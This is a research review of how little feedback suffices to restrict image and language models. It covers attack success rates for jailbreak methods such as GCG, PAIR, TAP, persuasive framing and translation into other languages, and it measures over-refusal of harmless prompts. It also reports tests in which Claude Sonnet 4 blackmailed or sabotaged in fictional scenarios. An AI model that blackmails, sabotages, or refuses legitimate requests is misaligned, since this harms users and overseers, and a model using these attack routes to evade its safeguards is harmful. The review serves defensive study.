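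The researchers' own method corrects the prompt's numerical representation instead of the picture. On the adversarial prompts for violence, four unprotected image models produced safe pictures 2 to 12 percent of the time. The method's strongest tested setting raised this to between 68 and 80 percent, so 20 to 32 percent of attempts still produced unsafe pictures. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, judged whether the pictures were safe. For nudity, the main judge was the detector that had steered the pictures, which makes a good result less convincing, although the researchers also report results from a second classifier.

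These results probably overstate the protection that a small amount of feedback would provide. The scoring networks were trained on far more data than a few hundred labels, and the attacks were not adaptive, since they were designed against other systems. The one white-box test added guidance to a model that already had preference-trained unlearning, so it does not measure guidance alone. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), a newer method for steering image models during generation, starts from the observation that open-source image models remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

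### Changing the weights with 500 judgments

A restriction in the weights at least stays with the model when someone downloads it. In *HERO*, Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with about 500 human judgments. In each round of their standard procedure, a person marks 64 pictures made from one prompt as good or bad, then picks the best of the good ones. Eight rounds produce 512 judgments. The researchers measured about half a second per mark and a few seconds for each choice of the best picture, so the feedback takes roughly five minutes in total.

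The method, HERO, turns these marks into a graded reward. A small network E learns to represent pictures as lists of numbers, with good pictures close to the best one and bad pictures further away. The reward for a picture x is the cosine similarity between its representation and that of the best picture:

R(x) = cos(E(x), E(x_best))

Its highest value is 1, when the two representations point in the same direction. The program then adjusts a small set of added weights in the image model to increase the likelihood of the denoising steps that led to high rewards. In a test with pictures of a narcissus reflected in water, the original model succeeded 40 percent of the time. Training with good-or-bad rewards raised this to 78 percent, and training with the graded reward raised it to 91 percent.

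HERO also saves the random starting noise behind each picture that the person marked as good. From the second round on, half of the new pictures start from noise close to that of the best picture, and the rest start from noise close to that of randomly chosen good ones. This produces more good pictures to learn from. Like censored sampling, HERO assumes that the original model can sometimes produce acceptable pictures.

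Hiranaka and colleagues trained the model to reduce nudity using one prompt, a single suggestive word. They then generated pictures from 14 potentially unsafe prompts taken from an earlier study. Training raised the share of safe pictures from 57.5 percent to 87.0 percent. Five minutes of feedback on one prompt therefore affected prompts that the person had never judged. The test of censored sampling could not show this because it used only one prompt.

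However, the 14 test prompts were close to what the model was trained on. All are brief, suggestive phrases, and one contains the training word. None is an explicit request for nudity, and the original model already responded safely more than half the time. Even so, about one in eight of the restricted model's pictures was unsafe. Fourteen prompts are also too few to reliably estimate the rate on other prompts.

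### The effect of the saved noise

In the safety test, the fine-tuned model generated each image from a saved noise pattern plus random variation with a tenth of the pattern's variance. This starting noise was about 95 percent correlated with the saved pattern. The gain of 29.5 percentage points therefore reflects changes to both the weights and the starting noise. Hiranaka and colleagues report no safety test of the fine-tuned model with fresh noise or of the original model with the saved noise.

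Either the fine-tuning or the saved noise could account for much of the gain. The researchers argue mathematically that a finished picture keeps some information about its starting noise, so noise that led to a clothed figure for one prompt may favor a similar composition for another. But fine-tuning affects every denoising step, while the person approved the saved noise only with the training prompt.

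It is unknown how much the saved noise contributed to the safety result. The nearest evidence is a comparison of training with saved noise and training with fresh noise on the task of drawing a black cat in a cardboard box. That comparison measured how fast the model learned, not how the finished model behaves on new prompts. Its description is also contradictory, because the text states that success with fresh noise did not grow significantly more slowly, yet presents this as a benefit of the saved noise. Running the same 14 prompts on the original and fine-tuned models, each with fresh and with saved noise, would settle the question.

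The answer matters in practice because the saved noise is not part of the weights. Someone who downloads the fine-tuned model will normally start from fresh noise, and would unintentionally lose any protection that came from the saved patterns. A hosted service could start every picture from the saved noise, but then all its pictures would start close to one of at most 64 patterns. In their tests on other tasks, Hiranaka and colleagues found that the pictures varied slightly less than the original model's.

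### Larger budgets and automated rewards

The 14 prompts come from Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*. Their method, D3PO, generates seven pictures from the same prompt and the same starting noise, and a person marks the unsafe ones. It treats every unmarked picture as preferable to every marked one and trains the image model on these preferences directly. For a denoising step w from a preferred picture and the corresponding step l from a rejected one, the training minimizes:

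−log σ(β log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l) / π_ref(l)))

Here π(w) is the probability of step w under the model in training, and π_ref(w) is its probability under the model from the previous round. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model in training may move from the previous one. The loss falls when the preferred step becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. A person judges only finished pictures, so the method assumes that every step toward a safe picture was better than the matching step toward an unsafe one. Each comparison therefore provides 20 training signals.

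The safety experiment used 10 rounds of 1,000 pictures, about 20 times as many judgments as HERO. By the end, the model consistently produced safe pictures, but Yang and colleagues measured safety only on the 14 training prompts and did not test new prompts or attacks. Their result shows that thousands of judgments can nearly eliminate unsafe pictures for a known list of prompts, but not whether more judgments make a restriction broader.

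The only direct comparison between HERO and D3PO is on malformed hands. The original model drew a normal hand 11.9 percent of the time. HERO reached 34.2 percent after 1,152 judgments, and D3PO reached 33.3 percent after 5,000. HERO seems to need about a quarter of the feedback, but Hiranaka and colleagues took the D3PO figure from the earlier paper, so different people judged the hands.

A newer method needs no new human judgments of pictures. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, used the numerical text representations of HPSv2, a version of CLIP that other researchers had already trained on a large set of human preferences between generated pictures. From these they defined a safety direction:

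v_safe = (average of safe descriptions − average of unsafe descriptions), scaled to length 1

When a training prompt is unsafe, the program shifts the prompt's representation along this direction and rewards pictures that match the shifted version. The model learns to produce a safer picture on a related subject. The only new input for the safety rule is a small set of contrasting descriptions.

The unsafe prompts in training all concerned nudity, but Kumar and colleagues tested the model on seven categories of harmful content. The share of inappropriate pictures fell from 48.9 to 18.07 percent. A restriction can spread beyond the category it was trained on without new picture labels, probably because HPSv2 already represents different kinds of unsafe content in similar ways. But the effect was weaker outside the training category. Detections of nudity fell by 98 percent, from 646 to 15,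 while the overall share of inappropriate pictures fell by 63 percent.

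## Language models trained on a few hundred examples: ordinary and reworded requests

Training an image model with HERO on one suggestive word also made its pictures safer on 14 other prompts. Language models trained on a few hundred example answers likewise refuse many requests that were not in their training data. How widely this refusal generalizes depends on the form of the training requests and the content of the example answers.

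### How many examples it takes

In an early experiment on the effect of the number of safety examples, Bianchi and colleagues added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of them to 20,000 general-purpose instructions and fine-tuned three open models from 2023 (LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B). The three models behaved similarly, and most of the detailed results are for LLaMA 7B.

Without safety examples in its training data, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions, according to the researchers' own reading of the answers. Adding 100 safety examples made the answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. Five hundred safety examples were only 2.4 percent of the training data. The model's general abilities hardly changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored 77.2 percent without safety examples and 77.1 percent with 2,000.

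The experiment does not give a failure rate for the restricted models. The researchers scored harmfulness with a reward model, on a scale from 0 to 4, and with OpenAI's content moderation service. On the malicious instructions, the model trained with 500 safety examples averaged 1.22 on the reward model's scale, which cannot be converted into a share of unsafe answers. The reward model also rated harmless answers to ordinary requests as harmful, because its training data came only from attempts to provoke bad answers. Two of the researchers also compared answers blind, and their results supported the general finding that the safety-trained models gave safer answers.

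In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested newer models. They trained the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 256 safety examples from the same collection, mixed with 1,024 general ones. The models then complied with 0 to 3 percent of the requests in AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, two standard collections of plainly worded harmful requests. The range was the same with 2,048 safety examples, because 256 had already left almost no room for improvement on requests of this kind.

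For comparison, the released chat version of Mistral 7B complied with 69 percent of the AdvBench requests and 78 percent of those in MaliciousInstruct. The released chat version of Llama 3.1 8B complied with 7 and 4 percent, respectively. A few hundred examples can therefore produce a model that refuses plainly worded harmful requests more reliably than some professionally trained models, though it also refuses many more harmless requests.

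The same result appears across a wide range of model sizes. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained 15 pretrained models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on 200 safety examples and 1,800 general ones. When the safety examples used plain refusals as answers, 12 of the 15 models gave harmful answers to at most 5 percent of the requests in each of two test sets. Gemma 2 2B, one of the smallest models, did worst, giving harmful answers to 17 percent of the requests in one set and 16 percent in the other.

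Even 200 examples may be more than this task needs. Kim and Kim also tested the pretrained models without further training, placing five example exchanges in the prompt, two of them about safety. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 4 percent of the requests in AdvBench and 3 percent of those in MaliciousInstruct. Two examples are too few to teach a model which requests are harmful, so it must have learned most of that distinction in pretraining. This directly supports the earlier idea that a small amount of feedback switches on a restriction whose boundaries the model largely already represents.

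### The cost in over-refusal

In the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, the model refused more harmless requests as the number of safety examples grew. The researchers tested it on 50 prompts from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as one about where to shoot a photo. With 2,000 safety examples, more than half of the model's answers showed over-refusal. With only 50 prompts, an observed rate of 50 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 37 to 63 percent.

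Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their training data contained too few harmless prompts that look harmful. Some newer methods deliberately include such prompts. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) starts from 1,200 safety examples and another 1,200 prompts chosen to counter over-refusal.

Kim and Kim found a second cause in the example answers. A typical refusal in the data is a stock statement, such as an apology for being unable to help, followed by a reason. The researchers trained separate models on the statement alone, the reason alone, and both. The table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama 3.1 8B refused after each kind of training.

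| Safety examples | Statement only | Statement, then reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52% | 61% | 29% |
| 512 | 68% | 63% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 64% | 29% |
| 2,048 | 84% | 65% | 30% |

All 12 models complied with between 0 and 6 percent of the harmful requests. Additional stock statements therefore improved safety very little and made the model refuse many more harmless prompts. When the answers contained only reasons, over-refusal stayed between 25 and 30 percent for Llama. In the other three models, it rose as the number of examples grew from 256 to 2,048: from 25 to 32 percent for Mistral 7B, from 32 to 40 percent for Gemma 2 9B, and from 35 to 46 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. It still remained well below the rates for answers with a refusal statement.

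A fixed opening seems to let the model learn to produce the same few words whenever a prompt sounds dangerous, without learning what makes a request harmful. Kim and Kim tested this by putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason. The phrase is not a refusal, yet the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 29 to 56 percent. Moving the refusal statement to the end of the answer reduced over-refusal from 61 to 40 percent, and using 15 different statements instead of one reduced it to 45 percent. The best result, 20 percent, came from using reasons that named the requested action, with no refusal statement.

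They also tested whether the model learned to link refusal to particular words. In one version of the training data, only the roughly 51 answers to requests containing "shoot" had a refusal statement. The resulting model helped with 36 of 50 harmless prompts containing that word, compared with 44 for a model trained without any refusal statements. The evidence for other words is weaker. For "kill", the difference was three prompts, and for "money", most of the decline also appeared in models whose refusal statements were tied to other words.

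GPT-3.5-turbo wrote all the refusals in the earlier dose experiment, and many share stock phrases such as "as an AI language model". Over-refusal in that experiment may be partly due to this uniform style, in which case more varied refusals would have caused less of it at the same dose.

The exact rates in the table need some care because Kim and Kim's automated judge counted a harmless request as refused if the answer contained any disclaimer or ethical warning, even when the model went on to help. Si and colleagues searched for refusal phrases and then had people check the answers. They measured only 22 percent over-refusal on XSTest for Llama 3.1 8B after training on plain refusals. The training data also differed, so the difference in judging may not explain the whole gap.

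Si and colleagues nevertheless found the same benefit from reasons. When they placed an explanation written by GPT-4 before each refusal, all 15 models refused fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 22 to 8 percent. However, harmful answers to XSTest's harmful prompts became 1 to 3 percentage points more common in 11 models and less common in none. On MaliciousInstruct, they rose in some models and fell in others. Kim and Kim's reason-only training sometimes led to a larger increase in harmful answers. Mistral 7B, trained on 512 examples, complied with 12 percent of MaliciousInstruct prompts after learning from reasons alone, compared with 3 percent after learning from complete refusals.

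### Questions, instructions and other forms

For their main experiment, Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite harmful questions as instructions, so that they could train models on the same requests in either form. For example, a question about how to do something illegal became an instruction to write a guide to it. Models trained on questions gave more harmful answers to malicious instructions than models trained on instructions did. Their average harmfulness was still low, so the safety behavior partly carried over from questions to instructions.

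A similar gap appeared with requests for opinions. Even the model without safety examples tended to disagree when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it complied when told to write an argument for the same claim. A developer who tested only with questions would overestimate the model's safety.

Training on both questions and instructions closed most of the gap. A model trained on half of each was about as safe on malicious instructions as one trained on the same total number of examples, all instructions. The researchers measured the mixed models' harmfulness and general abilities but not their over-refusal, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixing increases it. The experiment also covers few kinds of rewording, because they built many of the test prompts by adding set phrases to existing text. They did not test adversarial attacks and expected that experts would find ways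 around the restriction.

Research on unlearning, which trains a model to stop giving out particular information, offers a close parallel. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, used questions about 200 famous people. One of their methods trained Llama 3 8B to answer such questions with phrases like "I don't know". They then asked for information in other forms and measured how much the probability of the correct answer had fallen.

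| Form of the request | Fall for the targeted people | Fall for unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 58% | 48% |
| Fill in the blank | 34% | 29% |
| Multiple choice | 6% | 5% |

The restriction almost disappeared when questions were multiple-choice. The last column shows the opposite error, where the restriction affected questions about unrelated facts nearly as much as questions about the targeted people. The model had learned to refuse a form of request much more than it had learned to withhold information about particular people. A restriction can therefore both miss reworded requests and block harmless ones because all the training examples looked alike.

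The parallel is limited because the method targeted facts about celebrities, which a pretrained model may group less clearly than violent or illegal requests. It is also limited because the percentages describe probabilities inside the model, which can fall a good deal without changing the answer a user sees. The contrast between forms was smaller on Mistral 7B, with falls of 33, 24 and 11 percent for the targeted people.

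Ye and colleagues also edited the model's weights directly so that it would treat one person as another. On Llama 3 8B, this lowered the probability of the correct answer by 71 percent for questions, 60 percent for fill-in-the-blank prompts, and only 25 percent for multiple choice. The edit was much more precise than training on refusals, since the probability of correct answers about unrelated facts fell by at most 8 percent in any form. But even though it targeted the concept itself, it did not work equally well for every form of request.

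### Rewording tests on widely used models

Larger tests of reworded requests mostly use models with far more safety training than a few hundred examples. They indicate how much of the problem remains after that additional training.

For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) collected 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 topics, and rewrote each one in 20 ways. They tested eight models on the rewritten versions and used a fine-tuned language model, which agreed well with human labels, to judge the answers. Phrasing the requests as questions lowered the share answered by 1 to 13 percentage points in six of the eight models. Technical vocabulary raised the share by 8 to 19 points in all eight. Misspellings made little difference to most models but raised the share by 12 points for Gemma 7B.

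Changing the language had larger effects. Llama 3 8B answered 22 percent of the unsafe instructions in English, 27 percent in French and 60 percent in Malayalam, a language spoken in southern India. Gemma 7B went from 18 percent in English to more than 70 percent in Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi. These models had learned to follow instructions in these languages, but their refusals had not fully carried over. GPT-4o's rate changed by no more than 4 percentage points in any of the five languages tested, so the gap is avoidable. Mistral 7B answered far fewer requests in the three Indian languages than in English, but mainly because it struggled with the languages, so a low failure rate in translation can simply reflect poor comprehension.

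Refusal can also fail when only the tense of a request changes. Persuasive framing, which lies between ordinary rewording and a deliberate attack, had some of the largest effects in SORRY-Bench. With one type of persuasive framing, GPT-4o answered 90 percent of unsafe instructions, up from 30 percent.

Kim and Kim also used SORRY-Bench to test their models trained on 256 examples. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on complete refusals, complied with 27 percent of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 2 percent of those in AdvBench. It refused the most obvious harmful requests much more reliably than a broad range of them. However, some of SORRY-Bench's 44 topics are disputable, such as legal advice, which many developers allow. The much more extensively trained Llama 3 chat models complied with 22 and 35 percent of requests in the tests by Xie and colleagues, so training on 256 examples was not clearly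 worse, although differences in models and testing make this a rough comparison.

Average rates can hide much of the effect of rewording. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models from 2024 and 2025 an identical set of 370 harmful requests, each in five versions: the original wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect version. Anthropic's Claude judged all the answers, and its verdicts agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 185.

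The most dangerous rewording differed between models. Averaged over the five models, 8 to 13 percent of answers were unsafe, depending on the wording. Only six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording showed a statistically significant difference, and in most of those the new wording made the model safer. But different requests got unsafe answers in different wordings, so a much larger share of requests got an unsafe answer in at least one wording than in the original.

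| Model | Unsafe answer to the original wording | Unsafe answer to at least one of five wordings | Harmless prompts refused only after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 18% |

The wording, not chance, caused these differences. When Zhou and colleagues sent the original requests five times each to two of the models, with random sampling turned off, no safe answer became unsafe. The effect also remained when they excluded rewordings that had changed the meaning of the request. The last column comes from the same test on 250 harmless prompts. Rewording made the models' decisions less stable in both directions, so the problem is broader than a weak restriction. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* introduced a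 larger set for studying harmless prompts, with five variants for each of 2,000 prompts.

Depending on the model, 12 to 28 percent of requests failed in at least one of the five wordings. If the wordings had failed independently, the range would have been 26 to 58 percent. The actual range was lower because some requests tend to fail in several wordings and others in none. On average, a single wording revealed 53 percent of the failures that all five revealed together, and three wordings revealed 85 percent, so a tester with a limited budget can learn a lot from a second and third version of each request. The true share of requests that fail in some wording must be at least as high as the table shows. It is probably higher, because three of the four variants came from the same translation tool and users have many other ways to reword a request.

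### Reasons, variety and the number of examples

If sensitivity to wording remains in models with extensive safety training, collecting more examples of the same kind may not be the best remedy. Kim and Kim trained models on the same 256 requests, varying only the answers, and tested them on four harder collections, including SORRY-Bench and several with adversarial wording. Mistral 7B complied with an average of 27 percent of the requests after learning from bare refusal statements, 16 percent after learning from statements with reasons, and 15 percent after learning from reasons alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 25, 21 and 20 percent. Both models complied with fewer of the harder requests when the training answers explained the refusal, though the gain for Llama was modest. Kim and Kim varied the number of examples only in tests with plain requests, so their results don't show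 whether adding examples or adding reasons helps more on the harder ones.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared the number and content of training examples at a much larger scale. It studied harmful actions by Claude Sonnet 4 instead of harmful answers. The tests put the model in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. On average, the model took the harmful option 22 percent of the time.

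The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) of situations much like the test, in which the AI never took the harmful option. This reduced the rate only to 15 percent. They then generated new answers to such situations under instructions that encouraged the model to explain its ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. A similar amount of this data reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 percent.

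Training on a different kind of example achieved the same result with 3 million tokens, about one twenty-eighth as much data as the largest set of test-like situations. It reduced harmful actions in the original test to about 1 percent. In these examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the AI gives a considered answer. The AI is never in the dilemma itself and takes no action.

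The two kinds of training differed more clearly in a separate automated audit, which looked for a wider range of misconduct. Training on test-like situations improved the test score but not the audit results. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit result of the versions compared. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it had trained on test-like situations. The model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

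The advice conversations differ from the test-like transcripts in both their subject and the quality of their reasoning. One variation helps separate the two. Claude normally drafts an answer, then rewrites it while consulting the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19 percent, only slightly below the original 22 percent. Conversations about users' dilemmas therefore helped little by themselves, and most of the benefit came from the content of the answers.

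Training a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced its blackmail rate, from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories did not focus on blackmail or the other test situations. More varied prompts had a smaller effect. In a separate experiment, test results improved somewhat faster when ordinary safety training included descriptions of unused software tools and more varied background instructions.

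These results suggest that how widely a lesson applies matters more than the number of examples, at least once a model has seen enough examples to refuse plain requests. They fit the earlier point that a written answer contains a lot of information, only some of which concerns the rule. A stock apology mostly teaches phrasing, whereas an explanation uses more of the answer to describe which requests to refuse, and this can apply to requests that look nothing like the training example.

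It is less clear how well the result applies to a budget of a few hundred human judgments. The test-like transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens. At that length, 3 million tokens would make about 1,000 advice conversations, which is the top of the range for a small feedback budget. Shorter conversations would raise that number. Claude also wrote and revised the answers, so people contributed mainly the constitution and the design of the procedure. A developer with little labeling time might get more from writing careful principles and having a capable model apply them than from approving another few hundred refusals. None of these experiments directly compares these approaches for a content restriction.

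Kutasov and colleagues recommend training directly on a problem when the problem is itself narrow, such as susceptibility to one specific attack. Stray lettering in pictures is a narrow problem, but most content rules are broader.

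## Adversarial prompts against cheaply trained language models

Unlike someone who rewords a request in the ordinary way, an attacker is trying to defeat a restriction and can keep changing the prompt until something works. The harder collections on which Kim and Kim tested their models included adversarial wording, but they were fixed lists, so nobody adjusted the prompts to those models.

Two lines of research have used very little data to try to make released models more resistant to attack. One used a few thousand preferences, and the other used 66 statements about personality.

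### Preferences tested on unfamiliar attacks

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, collected 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public datasets and sorted them by hand into topics. They combined the requests with 20 attack styles from earlier research to create Egida, a dataset of 61,830 prompts. For testing, they set aside three groups of topics (illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes, and health) and nine attack styles, deliberately including some of the most successful styles. They trained models only on the other six groups and 11 styles, so a model could not pass the test by memorizing the attacks it had seen.

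The researchers trained four released chat models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Each model first answered the training prompts. Whenever it gave an unsafe answer, the researchers paired that answer with a safe one from another model. They then used direct preference optimization to make the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one. The loss has the same form as the D3PO loss for image models.

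With the full training sets of 2,153 to 6,410 examples, depending on the model, attack success on the unseen topics and styles fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report that after training, the most successful attack style worked around 5 percent of the time. They estimate that even their largest training runs would cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones at cloud prices.

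In three of the four models, most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 examples, while Qwen 2.5 7B kept improving steadily with more data. Two thousand examples cost little, but they are twice the upper limit of a small feedback budget and well beyond "a few hundred". In the result closest to such a budget, Llama 3.1 8B trained on 1,000 examples was safer than the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B. The researchers recommend safety datasets of at least a few thousand examples.

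People may need to approve fewer answers than there are training examples, because all versions of a request share one safe answer. Approving that answer can supply up to 11 attack-styled examples. Using more topics or attack styles without adding examples made little difference. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that varied prompts helped less than better answers, since new attack styles don't change the safe answers.

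Over-refusal varied by model. Llama 3.1 70B became the safest of the four, but after training on nearly 4,000 examples, it refused more than 20 percent of harmless prompts. The other three models' refusal rates stayed fairly stable at this scale. Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 70 percent of a particularly difficult set of harmless prompts when the researchers expanded its training data to 50,000 examples.

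### How well the judge agreed with people

Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled which answers in the Egida tests were unsafe. It also screened the safe answers for the training data, so the models may partly have learned to write what this classifier labels as safe.

To check the classifier, five of the researchers labeled 1,000 answers from ten models as safe, unsafe or uncertain, with three people labeling each answer. When uncertain labels were excluded, the classifier agreed with people 77.67 percent of the time. The researchers report 75.48 percent agreement among people and conclude that the classifier is about as reliable as a person.

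This comparison probably favors the classifier. The figure for people appears to count agreement only when all three chose the same label, while the classifier only has to match one person at a time. The paper's counts allow a fairer comparison. All three people chose the same label for 726 answers, and exactly two did for 247. Two people picked at random from the three would therefore agree about 81 percent of the time, slightly more often than the classifier agreed with people. Agreement was also easy to reach, because about 63 percent of the definite labels were "safe", and a judge that called every answer safe would have matched all of those.

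The judge's errors do not necessarily explain the fall in attack success. If its true and false positive rates stay the same during training, the formula for the expected measured rate gives:

measured fall = (TPR − FPR) × true fall

A judge with constant error rates makes an improvement look smaller, since TPR − FPR is at most 1. The risk is that training changes the style of the answers, which in turn changes the judge's error rates.

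Llama Guard 3 was also one of the four judges that did little better than chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Combining their verdicts did not solve the problem because they often made the same mistakes. That study's sample left out most plain refusals, while the Egida sample was random and included them, so both results can be correct. Neither sample came from models that had just received extra safety training, and such models' answers may be harder to judge.

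### Training against internal attacks

The attack prompts in Egida stayed the same throughout training, while latent adversarial training creates a new attack at every training step. This attack changes the activations, which are the numbers the model calculates from the prompt, and leaves the prompt itself unchanged.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe the model as two functions. The function f turns a prompt x into activations partway through the network, and g turns those activations into probabilities for the answer. The loss L is low when the model gives a particular answer a high probability. Each training example has a desired answer y, such as a refusal, and an unwanted answer ỹ. The program first looks for a small shift δ in the activations that makes the unwanted answer likely:

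choose δ to minimize L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

It then keeps the shift in place and adjusts the model's weights so that the desired answer becomes likely anyway:

change the weights to minimize L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

The limit ε keeps the shift small enough for the task to remain possible. Activations vary continuously, unlike words, so a program can find a harmful shift far more quickly than a harmful prompt. Many prompts may also push the activations in a similar direction, in which case training against one shift protects against all of them. This approach includes attacks in training, which was missing when Carmon and colleagues' classifier scored zero under attack.

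Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training with a version that adds shifts to the activations and to the numerical representation of the prompt, using the chat version of Llama 3 8B. Ordinary refusal training lowered the success rate of GCG, an automated attack that needs white-box access, from 19.7 to 3.9 percent, and the version with shifts lowered it to 0.9 percent. For PAIR, which needs only black-box access, ordinary refusal training raised the rate from 8.9 to 14.3 percent, while the version with shifts lowered it to 3.3 percent. The version with shifts took about nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, and the researchers still found prompts that worked when they tested their model by hand.

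This method needs a lot of data. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard version uses 4,947 harmful prompts with refusals, plus about 165,000 harmless examples to keep the model useful.

### Sixty-six statements about personality

In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) kept the training procedure but replaced the harmful prompts with 66 statements based on a public collection of personality questionnaire items. The desired answer is agreement for the 45 statements about desirable traits, such as "I choose words with care", and disagreement for the 21 about undesirable traits, such as malice. At each step, the program finds a shift that pushes the model toward the opposite answer, then trains the model to give the desired answer despite the shift. The researchers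 expected a model that firmly describes itself as careful and considerate to also refuse harmful requests, even though its new training data contained none.

Le and colleagues used 66 labeled statements, which is near the low end of a small feedback budget, and training took 5 to 10 minutes. They tested the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table shows success rates before and after training for white-box attacks (GCG and AutoPrompt), black-box attacks (PAIR and TAP), and AutoDAN, which works from templates.

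| Attack | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| GCG | 27% | 0% | 40% | 34% |
| AutoPrompt | 18% | 0% | 17% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 12% | 0% | 7% | 6% |
| PAIR | 25% | 3% | 15% | 11% |
| TAP | 26% | 6% | 21% | 20% |

The method worked very well on Llama 3 and barely at all on Llama 2. A more aggressive version reduced GCG's success on Llama 2 to 16 percent, but the model then answered only 60 percent of ordinary harmless requests, down from 78 percent. Le and colleagues also searched over many training settings and reported the versions with the lowest attack success among those that kept nearly all of their general knowledge. If the search used the same attacks as the final tests, the results are somewhat too favorable.

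On six other collections of harmful requests, Llama 3's average failure rate fell from 6.9 to 2.6 percent. The training statements mentioned no harmful requests, so all six collections were new to this stage of training. But Llama 3 already handled about 93 percent of those requests safely before this stage. Meta had used far more data to train it to refuse. The Egida models had also gone through their developers' preference training. These results show that training on a small amount of data can strengthen an existing restriction, but they don't show whether it can create one.

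### A model with weaker safety training

In a July 2026 follow-up, Merzouk and colleagues partly tested this difference. They used 66 statements, all about undesirable traits and all paired with "I do not agree with this statement". Each training step adjusted the shift 16 times, then updated the model four times. After tuning the method on Qwen3 8B, they applied it unchanged to Mistral 7B, whose chat version had much weaker safety training.

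After eight steps, GCG's success rate on Mistral 7B fell from 78 to 3 percent, PAIR's from 73 to 25 percent, and TAP's from 68 to 17 percent. The method can therefore strengthen weak refusals as well as stabilize strong ones. However, Mistral still complied with 33 percent of direct requests after training, down from 79 percent. Merzouk and colleagues expect longer training to reduce this further.

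The 3 percent success rate for GCG measures how well one automated method performed, not the most that someone with white-box access could obtain. Someone with that access can also make the request directly, with no attack, and on this model direct requests worked 11 times as often. Direct requests also outperformed GCG on Llama 3 in the earlier study, where they succeeded 5 percent of the time and GCG never did.

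### How much of the protection is over-refusal

After training on the personality statements, Llama 3 refused 97.3 percent of about 1,000 harmless prompts that look alarming. Le and colleagues report a rate of 99.6 percent for standard latent adversarial training but do not give the rate for the original model.

The prompts come from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which also reports the missing refusal rate. Before any such training, Llama 3 8B refused 69.3 percent of the prompts and Llama 2 7B refused 87.4 percent. These rates are high partly because the set contains only prompts that several leading models had refused. The later Llama 3.1 8B refused 31 percent and GPT-4o about 7 percent, so high refusal is still avoidable.

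The training therefore seems to have raised Llama 3's refusal rate on alarming but harmless prompts by about 28 percentage points. The original model answered about 31 percent of these prompts and the trained one less than 3 percent, so the model stopped answering roughly nine in ten of those it had previously answered. The exact difference is uncertain because the two rates come from different studies, and Cui and colleagues used no system prompt (general instructions placed before a conversation). The trained model still answered 99 percent of ordinary harmless requests, so the damage was mostly limited to the alarming ones.

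Merzouk and colleagues measured the rates before and after training under the same conditions on Qwen3 8B:

| Version of Qwen3 8B | Alarming but harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Original | 53% |
| Trained on personality statements | 66% |
| Standard latent adversarial training | 99% |

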